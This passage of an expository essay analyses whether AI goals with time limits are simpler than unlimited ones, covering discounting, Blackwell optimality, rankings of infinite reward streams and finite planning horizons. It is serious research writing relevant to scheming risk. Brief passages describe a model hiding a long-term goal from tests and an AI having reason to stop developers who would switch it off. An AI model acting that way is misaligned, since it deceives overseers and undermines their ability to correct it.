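Blackwell proved that a Blackwell-optimal plan exists whenever an agent can meet only finitely many situations and has finitely many actions. The theorem doesn't cover the investing collector because its rate can take infinitely many values. The best rate at which to stop investing rises with γ, so no plan stays best as γ approaches 1. If the rate can't go above 100, the best plan for every γ above 0.99 is to invest for 99 days and collect 100 stamps a day from then on. This plan also overtakes every other.

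*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) addresses how close to 1 the discount factor must be in general. It defines the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which the best discounted plans are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones, and proves that every finite problem has one. For the collector with a top rate of 100, this threshold is 0.99.

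A plan's success at one value of γ is a poor guide to where this threshold lies. One of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, put in terms of stamps, has two options. The first is one stamp now. The second is nothing today, six stamps tomorrow and a loss of eight the day after, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ². A collector with γ below 1/4 takes the one stamp now. Between 1/4 and 1/2 it prefers to wait, and above 1/2 it goes back to taking the one stamp now. With more steps, the choice can switch any number of times before it settles.

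It does settle in the end, because the difference between two plans' values is one polynomial in γ divided by another, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere crosses zero only finitely often. Grand-Clément and Petrik turn this into a bound by using a theorem on how close together two roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can be. Suppose there are S situations, all probabilities and rewards are fractions with the same denominator m, and no reward has a numerator larger than R. Then it is enough that γ is at least 1 − η, where

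η = 1 / (2 · N^(N/2 + 2) · (L + 1)^N),

N = 2S − 1 and L = 2 · S · R · m^(2S) · 4^S.

The collector with a top rate of 100 has S = 100, R = 100 and m = 1. The bound then requires a discount factor of 0.999…, with about 13,070 nines, although any factor above 0.99 would work. The bound is loose because it must cover every problem of the same size, whatever its structure. Grand-Clément and Petrik expect tighter bounds are possible.

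In a finite world, a discounted goal can lead to the same choices as Blackwell optimality, but the γ required depends on the world. Raising the collector's top rate from 100 to 1,000 raises the threshold for γ from 0.99 to 0.999. A goal with a fixed γ will therefore be too short-sighted for some worlds. Blackwell's rule doesn't fix a value of γ, but its description has to include the condition "for every γ close enough to 1".

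### Rankings that nobody can write down

A more sophisticated rule might rank every pair of streams. Economists have studied this with generations in place of days, and they usually impose two requirements that an undiscounted total seems to meet. The first is equal treatment, meaning that rearranging the rewards of finitely many days makes no difference. The second is the Pareto principle, which in its strong form makes one stream better than another if its reward is higher on at least one day and lower on none. They also want the ranking to be transitive, and to be complete in the sense that any two streams are either equally good or one is better.

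*The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) explored what several sets of such axioms imply about impatience. As Zame states Diamond's result, a complete and transitive ranking that meets both requirements can't be continuous when the distance between two streams is measured as the largest gap between them on any day. Tiny changes to the daily rewards can therefore sometimes cause a jump in the ranking.

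Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score can produce such a ranking, continuous or not. The result holds even if the collector gets either one stamp or none each day. A short argument shows why:

1. Assign every fraction between 0 and 1 to a different day, so that each day has one fraction. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a stamp on each day whose fraction is below r.
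2. Let y(r) be the same stream with one extra stamp on an empty day. By the Pareto principle y(r) must score higher than x(r), so there is a gap between their scores.
3. Take a larger number s. The stream x(s) has every stamp that x(r) has and infinitely many more. Moving the extra stamp in y(r) to one of those additional days doesn't change its score, by equal treatment, and x(s) is plainly better than the result. So x(s) scores higher than y(r).
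4. The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r, and every real number has a gap of its own. Each gap contains a fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such score can exist.

Therefore, if a goal has to be a program that returns a number, no program of any length can treat all days alike, respect every improvement and cover all streams. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) shows that no numerical score preserves the rankings produced by overtaking either.

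An agent could still compare streams in pairs, without giving either a score. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings of this kind exist, and *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers 2009) describes a way to obtain one from running totals. The method uses a free ultrafilter, which is a collection of "decisive" sets of days. For any set of days, either that set or its complement is decisive, but not both. The overlap of two decisive sets is decisive, and so is any set that contains a decisive set or leaves out only finitely many days.

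The ranking counts y as at least as good as x if the days on which y's running total is at least as high as x's form a decisive set. In the doubling-runs example, Alice leads on some days, Bob leads on others, and they tie on the rest. Exactly one of these three sets of days is decisive, so the ranking always either puts one of them ahead or counts them as equal. But nobody can write out the catalogue. The proof that it exists uses the axiom of choice, which lets us pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule.

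Zame proves that this is unavoidable. His theorems concern complete, transitive rankings of streams whose daily rewards can be any number from 0 to 1. They assume equal treatment and only a weak Pareto principle, under which a stream is better if it is higher on every single day. He shows that:

- no such ranking is measurable, meaning regular enough to have a well-defined probability of putting one randomly chosen stream above another;
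- the standard axioms of set theory, with only a weaker form of choice that suffices for almost all of formal economics, neither prove nor refute that such a ranking exists;
- even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can prove that a ranking defined by an explicit formula meets the conditions.

The last two results rely on models of set theory built by assuming that a further "large cardinal" axiom is consistent. The first needs no such assumption and applies directly to description length. Any ranking that a program can compute from two streams is measurable, even if the program only approximates the answer and keeps revising it. A complete ranking that meets Zame's conditions is not measurable, so no program can compute it, even in this weaker sense.

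Lauwers obtains a similar result for streams of zeros and ones, which covers a collector that gets at most one stamp a day. He assumes equal treatment and an intermediate Pareto principle, under which a stream is at least as good as another if it is never lower, and strictly better if it is also higher on infinitely many days. If a complete ranking had these properties, there would be a non-Ramsey set, another object that requires the axiom of choice. He concludes that any ranking that meets both requirements either leaves some pairs unranked or has no explicit description.

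Zame's paper also contains a false theorem, which states that any ranking with equal treatment, complete or not, leaves almost all pairs of streams without a strict order. In a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample that strictly ranks almost all pairs, and they confirm that the other theorems stand. But the faulty step is valid for measurable rankings, so the result still holds for any ranking with equal treatment that a program could compute. For example, suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin every day and get a stamp for heads. Their long-run averages are practically certain to be equal, and the lead is practically certain to change hands infinitely often, so the overtaking criterion can't rank them.

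These theorems cover every conceivable stream, including those that no program could generate. The impossibility results do not apply if an agent compares only streams that some program can generate, because one can number those streams 1, 2, 3 and so on, and define a complete ranking by placing them one at a time. But the ranking would depend on the numbering, and no program could construct it in general, because a program can't always tell whether one stream will ever exceed another.

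### When the total is finite

However, an agent may never face an infinite total. If the collector knows that the world will last exactly H more days, "maximise the total for ever" ranks plans the same way as a goal with a horizon of H days. The goal doesn't need to state a deadline, because the collector's world model already includes one. The investing collector would then spend about half the remaining time raising its rate.

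Even if the collector is sure that the world will end some day, the expected number of days can be infinite. Suppose the world has a 1/n chance of lasting at least n days. The chance that it lasts forever is then zero, but the expected number of days is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. For the expectation to be finite, the chances of a very long future must fall faster than this, or the number of days must have a fixed maximum. The collector must also assign zero probability to collecting forever, since even a one-in-a-billion chance brings the infinite totals back. An agent that learns from evidence would rarely become that certain, so the assumption would probably have to be built in.

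In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoid infinite totals by considering only environments in which an agent's total reward can't exceed 1. This keeps the definition of the goal short, but it excludes a world that offers a stamp a day forever, each worth the same. That world fits the framework only if later stamps count for less, for instance half a point for the first day's stamp, a quarter for the second and an eighth for the third. The discount is then part of the environment instead of the goal, but someone still has to specify it.

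Another way to limit the total is to cap the score, so that N stamps are worth N/(N + 1). Every finite total then has a different score, but every infinite total scores 1, so a collector with this goal is again indifferent between one stamp a day and two. It would also be much more cautious than before, since a second stamp adds 1/6 to its score and a hundredth adds only about 1/10,000.

Even when every plan has a finite score, there may be no best plan. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the reward for stopping keeps rising towards 1. An agent that lives for ever and doesn't discount always does slightly better by waiting one more step, so it never stops. If the agent were told to accept any reward within 1 per cent of the highest possible, it would stop once the reward reached 99/100, but this adds a number to the goal's description.

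Goals about a state of affairs avoid most of these problems. Suppose the collector wants its album to eventually hold a complete set of Victorian stamps. A plan scores 1 if this happens and 0 if it doesn't, so no sum can diverge and the goal needs no deadline or discount. The model in Carlsmith's example, which still cares about a maths problem after its five minutes are up, could have a goal of this kind. The description does need a small addition to specify whether the set must be complete on some day or from some day onwards.

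An unlimited, undiscounted goal of completing a set doesn't distinguish between finishing this year and finishing in a million years. If waiting carries no risk, a collector with this goal can keep putting off the start by another day without giving up anything it wants. Adding "as soon as possible" would fix this, but the goal would then take a few more bits to specify.

Completing an unlimited goal about quantities takes extra bits, as does adding a deadline. Suppose that naming a rule such as overtaking takes 5 bits, the same as "stop after". If there is only one such rule, the odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the unlimited goal become even. If the long-run average, overtaking and Blackwell optimality each take 5 bits and all count as unlimited goals, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of an unlimited goal.

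A trained network may not have a complete goal. Training never involves comparing two endless streams of stamps, so a network could learn that more stamps are better without learning any rule for infinite totals. A goal with that gap could be as short as assumed in the original argument. It would still rank any two plans that lead to different finite totals, which may cover every choice the network faces in training. If the network later has to choose between one stamp a day forever and two, the goal doesn't determine its choice, which will depend on other parts of the network, such as how many days ahead it plans.

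## Whether the time limit belongs to the goal, the beliefs or the planning

A stamp collector whose goal ends at midnight might throw away a catalogue of stamps that go on sale next spring. A collector that wants stamps for ever would also throw it away if it believed that everything would end at midnight, or if its planning never looked past midnight. Only the first collector has a time limit in its goal. A limit in a collector's beliefs adds to the description of its world model instead, and a limit in its planning adds to the description of its planner, the procedure that turns a goal and a world model into actions.

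### Discounting as a chance of survival

The standard example concerns the discount factor γ. Suppose a collector adds up its stamps without any discount, but each night there is a probability of 1 − γ that collecting ends for good, whatever the collector does. It is sure of today's reward, r(1). It gets tomorrow's only if collecting survives tonight, which has probability γ, and it gets the reward at step t only if collecting survives t − 1 nights, which has probability γ^(t−1). The expected total is therefore

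r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + …

This is the same discounted sum, but γ now describes the world instead of the goal. The collector ranks its plans exactly as it would if it expected to continue forever and discounted by γ.

Some engineers prefer this account of γ to the usual explanation that it keeps an infinite sum bounded. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls the usual explanation unsatisfactory because it doesn't explain what the number means. The paper's example is a machine that makes one decision an hour and has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, which gives a γ of about 0.999998. For a much lower γ of 0.95, *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) calculates an average of 19 more periods after the present one.

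A constant risk of ending also gives a goal with no time limit a finite expected total reward without adding to the goal's text, as long as the daily rewards are bounded. Specifying γ in the world model still takes bits. But if the risk is real, a world model that predicts well will already include it, so the discount adds nothing to the agent's description.

The idea goes back to Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, the paper that founded the theory of such games. Two players choose their moves at the same time. The moves determine a payment from one player to the other and the probabilities of what happens next, which always include some chance that the game stops. The players simply add up the payments. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, shows why the total stays finite. If no payment is larger than M and the chance of stopping is always at least s, the expected total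 is at most

M + (1 − s)·M + (1 − s)²·M + … = M/s.

If payments are at most one stamp and the chance of stopping is at least one in ten, that is 10 stamps. The theory is much harder for games that never stop. According to Vrieze's *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces* (1987), work on these games began in 1957, but nobody knew until 1981 whether they always have a value, meaning an amount that each side can secure or come arbitrarily close to securing.

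In Shapley's games the chance of stopping can depend on the players' moves. Vrieze explains that such a game is equivalent to a discounted one in which the interest rate can vary with the situation and the moves. A move that leaves a 90 per cent chance of continuing corresponds to an interest rate of about 11 per cent, and one that leaves a 99 per cent chance corresponds to about 1 per cent. A constant discount is the special case in which the players' moves don't affect how long the game lasts.

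### Buying a longer future

Suppose collecting has a 10 per cent chance of ending each night, perhaps because the collector's computer is unreliable. The collector can either collect one stamp a day, starting today, or spend today making a backup, which brings in no stamps but cuts the risk to 1 per cent a night, starting tonight.

Without a discount, the collector expects 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 stamps if it starts collecting today and 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99 if it makes the backup first, so it makes the backup. It would give up a day's stamps even to raise its nightly chance of survival from 90 to 91 per cent.

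Another collector faces no risk, but its goal includes a γ of 0.9. Collecting from today is again worth 10. Making a backup first would only delay collecting by a day, which lowers the value to 9, so the collector doesn't make one. Without the option of a backup, the two collectors would make the same choices.

| Collector | Collect from today | Back up first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount, 10% nightly risk | 10 | 99 | Back up |
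| γ = 0.9, no risk | 10 | 9 | Collect |
| γ = 0.9, 10% nightly risk | 5.3 | 8.2 | Back up |

The last row shows that a discount in the goal weakens an agent's reason to survive but doesn't remove it. A collector that discounts and also faces a real risk still loses stamps if it stops running, so it has a reason to make the backup. That reason comes from the risk, because no backup can change the γ in its goal. This collector would give up a day's stamps to make the backup only if doing so raised its nightly chance of survival above about 93.4 per cent, compared with 90.9 per cent for the collector without a discount.

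*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) applies the equivalence to endings outside the agent's control, and warns that a constant γ may be inaccurate when the ending depends on what the agent does. This difference matters to a developer who wants a short-sighted AI. An AI that is short-sighted only because it expects its developers to switch it off tonight has a reason to stop them, while an AI whose goal ends tonight does not.

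The equivalence also assumes that whatever stops the agent also stops the rewards. An agent that wants stamps to exist, whoever owns them, could place standing orders with dealers just before it stops, so that more stamps are made afterwards.

Carlsmith mentions people who discount the future only because it is uncertain or hard to affect. Such a person may do nothing about the year 2150, but would have a reason to act if they found a reliable way to improve it. An observer who saw only this person's everyday choices could easily conclude that the person's goals end within their own lifetime.

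Beliefs about survival also change with experience, while a discount in the goal need not. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) considers an agent that faces a constant risk but doesn't know how large it is. If the agent's uncertainty about the rate follows a gamma distribution, a common choice with two parameters, α and β, its chance of surviving for a time t is

1/(1 + t/β)^α.

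With α = 1, these are the hyperbolic weights that led an agent to switch from $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. An agent whose beliefs about survival give the same weights doesn't switch. Surviving for 30 days is evidence that the risk is low, and it raises β by 30. If β started at one day, it is now 31, and the agent has a 31/32 chance of surviving one more day. The $110 tomorrow is therefore worth about $106.56 today, which is more than $100, so the agent still waits.

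### A planner that stops early

A chess program that searches five moves ahead has the goal of winning, even if it allows a checkmate on the sixth. On a faster computer, it can search further without any change to its goal. Similarly, a collector that wants stamps forever could ignore everything beyond the tenth day because its planner doesn't search that far.

A limit on planning can be a number in the planner's program, where it takes about as many bits as a deadline in the goal. But the program may not state the limit. If a planner searches until its computing time runs out, how far ahead it looks depends on the hardware. Designers also sometimes shorten an agent's planning on purpose, because errors in a world model build up over a long plan. In all these cases, the agent's behaviour suggests a shorter-term goal than the one it has.

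Suppose a collector always picks the action that leads to the most stamps over the next ten steps. It could have the goal "stamps over the next ten steps" and a planner with no limit, or the goal "stamps" and a planner that searches ten steps ahead. If it makes a new plan at every step and always expects to carry it out, its choices will be the same either way. By the earlier estimates, the limit adds 12 bits to the goal or, if the planner's language is similar, about 12 bits to the planner. Comparing only the goals therefore gives odds of 4,096 to 1 in favour of the unlimited one, even though the odds between the whole agents are roughly even.

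### Simplicity and the choice of split

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general version of this. They wanted to know whether an AI could work out what people want by watching what they do, given that people often act against their own interests. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a planner p and a reward function R. The planner takes in the reward function and produces a policy π, so a pair fits the person's behaviour if

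p(R) = π.

Any reward function can be part of a fitting pair, because the planner can ignore it and output π. For example, one could describe a lifelong stamp collector as wanting only coins but having a planner that always produces stamp collecting.

A preference for simplicity might seem to rule out such descriptions, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. They construct three odd pairs that fit any policy:

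- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever next action has the highest reward, with a reward of 1 for the action that π would take and 0 for any other;
- a planner that takes whichever next action has the lowest reward, with those rewards reversed.

A short program can turn any fitting pair into one of these, by running the planner on the reward function to get π and then building the odd pair from π. If c is the length of that program, then for every pair (p, R) that fits,

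K(odd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

The odd pairs are therefore always within c bits of the shortest description. This holds only if the language is reasonable, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward function hardly changes the length of a description. An agent that wants stamps and plans well is about as simple to describe as one that hates stamps and always picks the plan that is worst by its own standards. They argue, without proving it, that a sensible description of a person is probably longer than the odd ones because it must include many details about human error, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

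The pair with the highest-reward planner is relevant to the claim that next-action goals are the simplest of all. It describes every agent, even one that spends thirty years completing an album, as having a goal about its next action and no foresight. This goal isn't short, because it contains the agent's entire policy. One of the shortest descriptions of an agent can therefore include a next-action goal even when the agent is not short-sighted in any ordinary sense.

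The result also means that if c is larger than 12 bits, a preference for short descriptions can't reliably distinguish a ten-step goal from a ten-step planner, even if one has a slightly shorter description.

### Telling the limits apart

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so no further observation of behaviour could help. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward function that can't come from behaviour alone. But modest assumptions may be enough. They cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences while also looking for specific weaknesses such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting.

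If a developer is willing to assume that a collector has one of the three kinds of limit, new situations can help to identify which:

| New situation | Goal covers ten days | Believes collecting ends in ten days | Plans only ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that collecting will continue for years | No change | Starts planning for later years | No change |
| It gets much more computing time | No change | No change | Can plan further ahead |
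| A trusted dealer says that an order today will bring 50 stamps next month | Ignores the offer | Ignores it while it holds the belief | May place the order, since the dealer has done the forecasting |

These tests also assume that the collector doesn't recognise them as tests. Carlsmith points out that a model which wants gold coins over all time and understands its training might hide its goal by refusing to give up coins now for more coins later.

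The other approach is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only with four tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and judge from the odds that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites, but combined with these different beliefs they lead to the same call.

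If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could settle the matter. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. The variables in a neural network don't come with labels, so a researcher looking for a time limit in one must first work out which parts represent time, stamps or the end of a plan.

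### Whether the goal is a separate part

We can tell which of two agents is simpler by comparing the texts of their goals only if the goal is a separate part of the agent, and the planner and world model stay the same when the goal changes. Many chess programs are built roughly like this. One part scores positions and another searches through possible moves, so a programmer can change what the program aims for and reuse the search. In an agent with this structure, a deadline in the goal adds its 12 or 24 bits to the agent's total length. Hubinger's toy analysis, which adds up the lengths of the three parts, assumes a structure of this kind.

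Carlsmith doubts that trained models will necessarily have a goal separable from the rest of the model. He thinks some discussions of scheming picture a model as a "goal-achieving engine" with a "goal slot", where a new goal in the slot immediately redirects the whole engine. He allows that future models may work like this but is sceptical that people do. He imagines a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. Very small changes to the strengths of the connections in the man's brain seem unlikely to make him devote himself to the distant future instead. More than a separable goal would probably have to change. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as conclusive, because people have poor intuitions about what many small changes can achieve. Some people, for example, wrongly thought that eyes could not evolve.

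He also raises the possibility that a model's goals and abilities are mixed together in Carlsmith's "tangled kludge" of rules of thumb, impulses and habits of attention. A stamp-collecting model with such a mix might habitually answer dealers the same day, prefer stamps that arrive soon and avoid spending the last of its budget. Together these habits could make it behave as if it cared only about the next week, though no part of it contains a deadline. Removing the time limit would mean changing many habits, and the number of bits needed to specify "stop after" doesn't indicate how many bits those changes would take.

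Such a model might later acquire a more definite goal. In one of Carlsmith's examples, training on gold coins at first produces only a vague collection of tendencies towards getting coins. When the model reflects on these tendencies, it settles on the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time. He is cautious about expecting this, since some people have little inclination to reflect this way, and those who do still often choose short-term goals.

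## Whether a shorter goal gives simpler behaviour

Much of the evidence that neural networks favour simplicity is about the functions they compute, which for an agent means its behaviour. If training favours simple behaviour, the extra bits needed to add "stop after 1,000 steps" to a goal matter less than whether that limit makes the agent's policy simpler or more complex.

In one sense, a short goal always leads to a short policy. Suppose a general planner can find a best policy for any goal in any finite world, and let c be its length in bits. For a goal G and the policy π that the planner finds,

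K(π | world model) ≤ K(G | world model) + c.

By this measure, a deadline that adds 24 bits to a goal raises the limit on the policy's length by only 24 bits. A short program can play perfect chess by searching every possible game, but it would take far too long to run. A trained network has limited time for each action and a limited number of parameters. The experiments on simplicity also measured how well a function's outputs compress, and ordinary compression would not detect that a short but very slow program had produced them. So a goal that can be stated briefly can still require behaviour that counts as complicated for a network.

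### Behaviour with and without a clock

The usual way to find the best policy for a fixed deadline is backward induction, which starts from the last step. Let v_n(s) be the highest total reward an agent can expect from situation s with n steps left. With no steps left, v_0(s) = 0. For larger n,

v_n(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · E v_(n−1)(s′) ],

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and E means the expected value. The best action is the one that gives the maximum, and it can change with n.

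A driving task from Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, shows how. A car is stuck in a queue nine places from its exit, and it earns a reward of 1 only if it gets there. If it waits its turn, it has a 50 per cent chance of moving up a place. If it overtakes, it has an 80 per cent chance of moving up and a 10 per cent chance of a crash that ends the episode. Suppose the car is one place from the exit, and that it stays where it is in the remaining 10 per cent of cases. Without discounting, its chances of reaching the exit are:

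| Steps left | If it waits now | If it overtakes now | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | Overtake |
| 2 | 90% | 88% | Wait |
| 3 | 95% | 89% | Wait |

With two steps left, the car can wait first and overtake only if it has to. This gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The collector that could invest in getting stamps faster also changed its behaviour as its deadline approached.

With no deadline and a constant γ below 1, a car that waits and doesn't move faces the same endless future as before, so its best action stays the same. In the formula, v_n and v_(n−1) become the same function, and n disappears. With γ = 0.9, always waiting is worth about 0.91 and always overtaking about 0.88, so the car always waits. If γ is below about 0.86, it always overtakes, as does a car that counts only the next reward. Every finite problem with a constant discount and no deadline has a best policy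 that is stationary, meaning it doesn't change over time.

In a finite problem, an endless undiscounted goal that uses Blackwell's rule has a stationary best policy, meaning one that depends on the current state but not on the time. A receding horizon doesn't require tracking time either, because the agent always looks the same number of steps ahead. With a fixed deadline, the best policy generally depends on how much time is left.

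Pardo and colleagues tested agents that had a deadline they couldn't see. In their simplest problem, an agent can stay put for no reward or jump into a trap. Jumping earns 1 point at once but loses 1 point at every later step. With ten steps, the best plan is to stay for nine and jump on the tenth, for a total of 1. An agent that can't tell the steps apart does best by never jumping, for a total of 0.

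In another task, an agent lost 1 point for each move across a small grid, two squares were worth 50 and 20 points, and the episode ended after three steps. The agent without a clock set off for the nearest prize even when it couldn't arrive in time. The best policy for this task doesn't need a clock, but not having one distorted the agent's learning. Its estimate of each square's value mixed cases where it still had time to move on with cases where it didn't, so it credited distant squares with prizes it couldn't reach in time.

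Pardo and colleagues then trained agents on 19 simulated control tasks, nearly all with a limit of 1,000 steps, with and without the remaining time as an input. Including the time significantly improved performance and made training more stable. With γ = 0.99, the two versions often performed equally well at first, but in some tasks the version without the time input stopped improving once it was good enough to reach the time limit regularly. With γ = 1, training without the time input often broke down. The results are learning curves for separate tasks, with no single figure for the size of the effect.

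The clock also changed how the agents moved. A one-legged robot with 300 time steps to travel as far as possible learned to throw itself forward at the end, even though it would then fall over. In a separate experiment, the learning algorithm treated the time limit as an interruption and estimated the reward that would have followed. A robot trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps went on to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Short episodes therefore don't by themselves make agents adapt their behaviour to a deadline.

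A deadline complicates behaviour much more in some problems than in others. According to Tseng's *Solving H-Horizon, Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to Log(H)* (1990), if a discounted problem has only one best stationary policy, the best plan for a deadline follows that policy until a final stretch. The length of this stretch has a limit that doesn't depend on how far away the deadline is, so a collector with a distant deadline could ignore it for most of its life.

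When several stationary policies are equally good, the best action may keep changing however many steps are left. In Tseng's example, an agent moves between two rooms, and the only cost depends on which room it ends in. From either room, it can go to the other or toss a coin to pick its next room. The best choice in each room depends on whether the number of steps left is odd or even, so it switches at every step.

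A clock can also make behaviour simpler. If every episode starts in the same way and nothing in it is random, an agent can follow a fixed timetable and ignore its surroundings. Pardo and colleagues point out that such a policy can be easier to learn than one that responds to each situation. They also give reasons why agents without a clock often do fairly well, such as that a robot running in one direction can judge the time from the distance it has covered.

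### How many policies can be best

A clock is only one source of complexity. Among goals that need no clock, more patient ones can require a wider range of behaviour. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, fix the possible situations, the actions and the immediate reward for each action, but let the consequences of actions vary. They then count the policies that are best in at least one of the resulting worlds. With S situations and A actions there are A^S policies in all, and their theorem has three parts:

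- If γ = 0, only one policy can be best, provided that no situation has a tie for the highest immediate reward.
- Raising γ never removes a policy from the set.
- If γ is close enough to 1, the set contains at least A^(S−2) policies, provided that some situations offer a lower top reward than others.

With ten situations and two actions, only one of the 1,024 possible policies can be best when the discount factor γ is 0, but at least 256 can be best when γ is close to 1.

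The first part holds because an agent with γ = 0 takes the highest immediate reward wherever it leads. The proof of the second part slows the world down. If the world has an 8/9 chance of standing still at each step, an agent with γ = 0.9 ranks its policies exactly as an agent with γ = 0.5 does in the original world. The proof of the third part uses a world with one high-reward situation and one low-reward situation, neither of which the agent can leave. In every other situation, one action leads to the high-reward situation and all the others lead to the low-reward one. A patient enough agent must choose the right action in each of these situations, whatever the immediate rewards, and any of the available actions could be the right one.

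Once the rewards are known, specifying the best policy takes no additional bits at γ = 0. Near γ = 1, it can take at least 8 bits with ten situations and at least 998 with a thousand. These extra bits describe the world, so an agent that relies on habits needs to store them separately, but an agent with a good world model and a planner doesn't.

The theorem also requires fixed rewards. Jiang and colleagues note that if the reward could change along with the world, every policy could be best at every γ. An approval score that includes a forecast of the distant future is a reward of this kind, so an agent that cares only about its next score can behave in as many ways as one that values distant rewards.

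A larger set of possible policies causes trouble when the world model is inaccurate, because the planner has more ways to exploit the model's mistakes. Suppose the agent's performance is judged with a discount factor g, but it plans with a smaller one, γ. Let n be the number of times it has observed the result of each action in each situation, N the number of policies that can be best at γ, and M the largest possible reward. If the agent knows the rewards, which are never negative, then with probability at least 1 − δ it loses no more than

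M(g − γ) / ((1 − g)(1 − γ)) + (2M / (1 − γ)²) · √( ln(2·S·A·N/δ) / (2n) )

compared with the best policy. The first term is the price of planning with too short a horizon. The second is the price of an inaccurate model, which rises with γ and falls as the agent gets more data. The bound is too loose to choose γ with, since for g = 0.99 and γ = 0.9 the first term is already 90M and no policy can earn more than 100M. But it does suggest that a horizon somewhere in the middle should work best.

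Jiang and colleagues checked this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds with ten situations and two actions. They estimated each world from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short sequences of random actions, found the best policy for the estimated world at various values of γ, and scored it in the true world with g = 0.99. On average, the best γ for planning was well below 0.99 for every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased. They found a similar pattern in a search program with an accurate simulator, which did best at a moderate search depth. The best depth increased when the program could sample more possible futures.

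*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a related formula for agents that act on imperfect estimates of value. An error in the estimates can cause a loss up to 2γ/(1−γ) times as large, which is 18 times for γ = 0.9 and 198 times for γ = 0.99.

In these experiments the planner used a short horizon, but its performance was always judged on long-term results. A network trained for long-term results might therefore act short-sightedly early on, when its world model is poor, and look further ahead as the model improves. Observers could mistake this for a change in its goal.

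### A few bits of horizon, a great deal of work

A deadline of one million steps takes only 20 binary digits to write, but backward induction needs a million rounds to plan for it, and one more digit can double the number of rounds. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that deciding whether a given action is a best first action for a given problem and deadline is EXPTIME-complete, so no method can avoid this kind of growth in every case.

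*Metastability-Containing Turing Machines* (2026) defines EXPTIME as the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in at most 2^p(n) steps, where n is the length of the input and p is some polynomial. A problem is EXPTIME-complete if it belongs to this class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a program stops within T steps, where T is written in binary. No EXPTIME-complete problem has an algorithm that always finishes in polynomial time. This is proven, whereas the similar claim about NP-complete problems is still a conjecture.

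The proof shows that backward induction can imitate a computer. Choosing the better of two actions takes the larger of two values, and an even chance of two outcomes adds their values and halves the sum. Through a chain of translations, Balaji and colleagues build a decision problem that carries out a program's steps, so that the best first action depends on whether the program stops in time. The result settled a question open since 1987, when *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, covered the cases where the deadline is not much larger than the problem itself, which take only polynomial time.

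Endless discounted problems can also be solved in polynomial time. Because their best policy is stationary, the same unknown values appear on both sides of the formula, and linear programming can solve for them all at once instead of working back from a distant end. Backward induction can still be slow, because a γ very close to 1 is short to write but may require exponentially many rounds. Another standard method, which improves a policy step by step, can be slow even in problems with no randomness. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) constructs problems where this method moves through its policies like a binary counter, going up by one each time.

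Deadlines and discounts differ less for an agent that can accept a nearly perfect plan. For any fixed discount factor γ below 1, Tseng's method gets within a chosen margin of the best result for a deadline H, and the computation it needs grows only with the logarithm of H. It can reach extremely fine margins in polynomial time, so the hard discounted cases are those where two first actions are almost equal in value, and a network that chose the wrong one would lose almost nothing.

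The contrast can even reverse for an agent that can't observe its whole situation, such as a stamp collector that can't see inside dealers' warehouses. Nearly any agent outside a laboratory is in this position. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) reports that finding the best policy for such an agent is exponentially hard with a finite deadline, but undecidable for a discounted reward over an endless future, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) mentions that, as far as its authors know, the complexity for such agents is still unknown when the deadline is written in binary.

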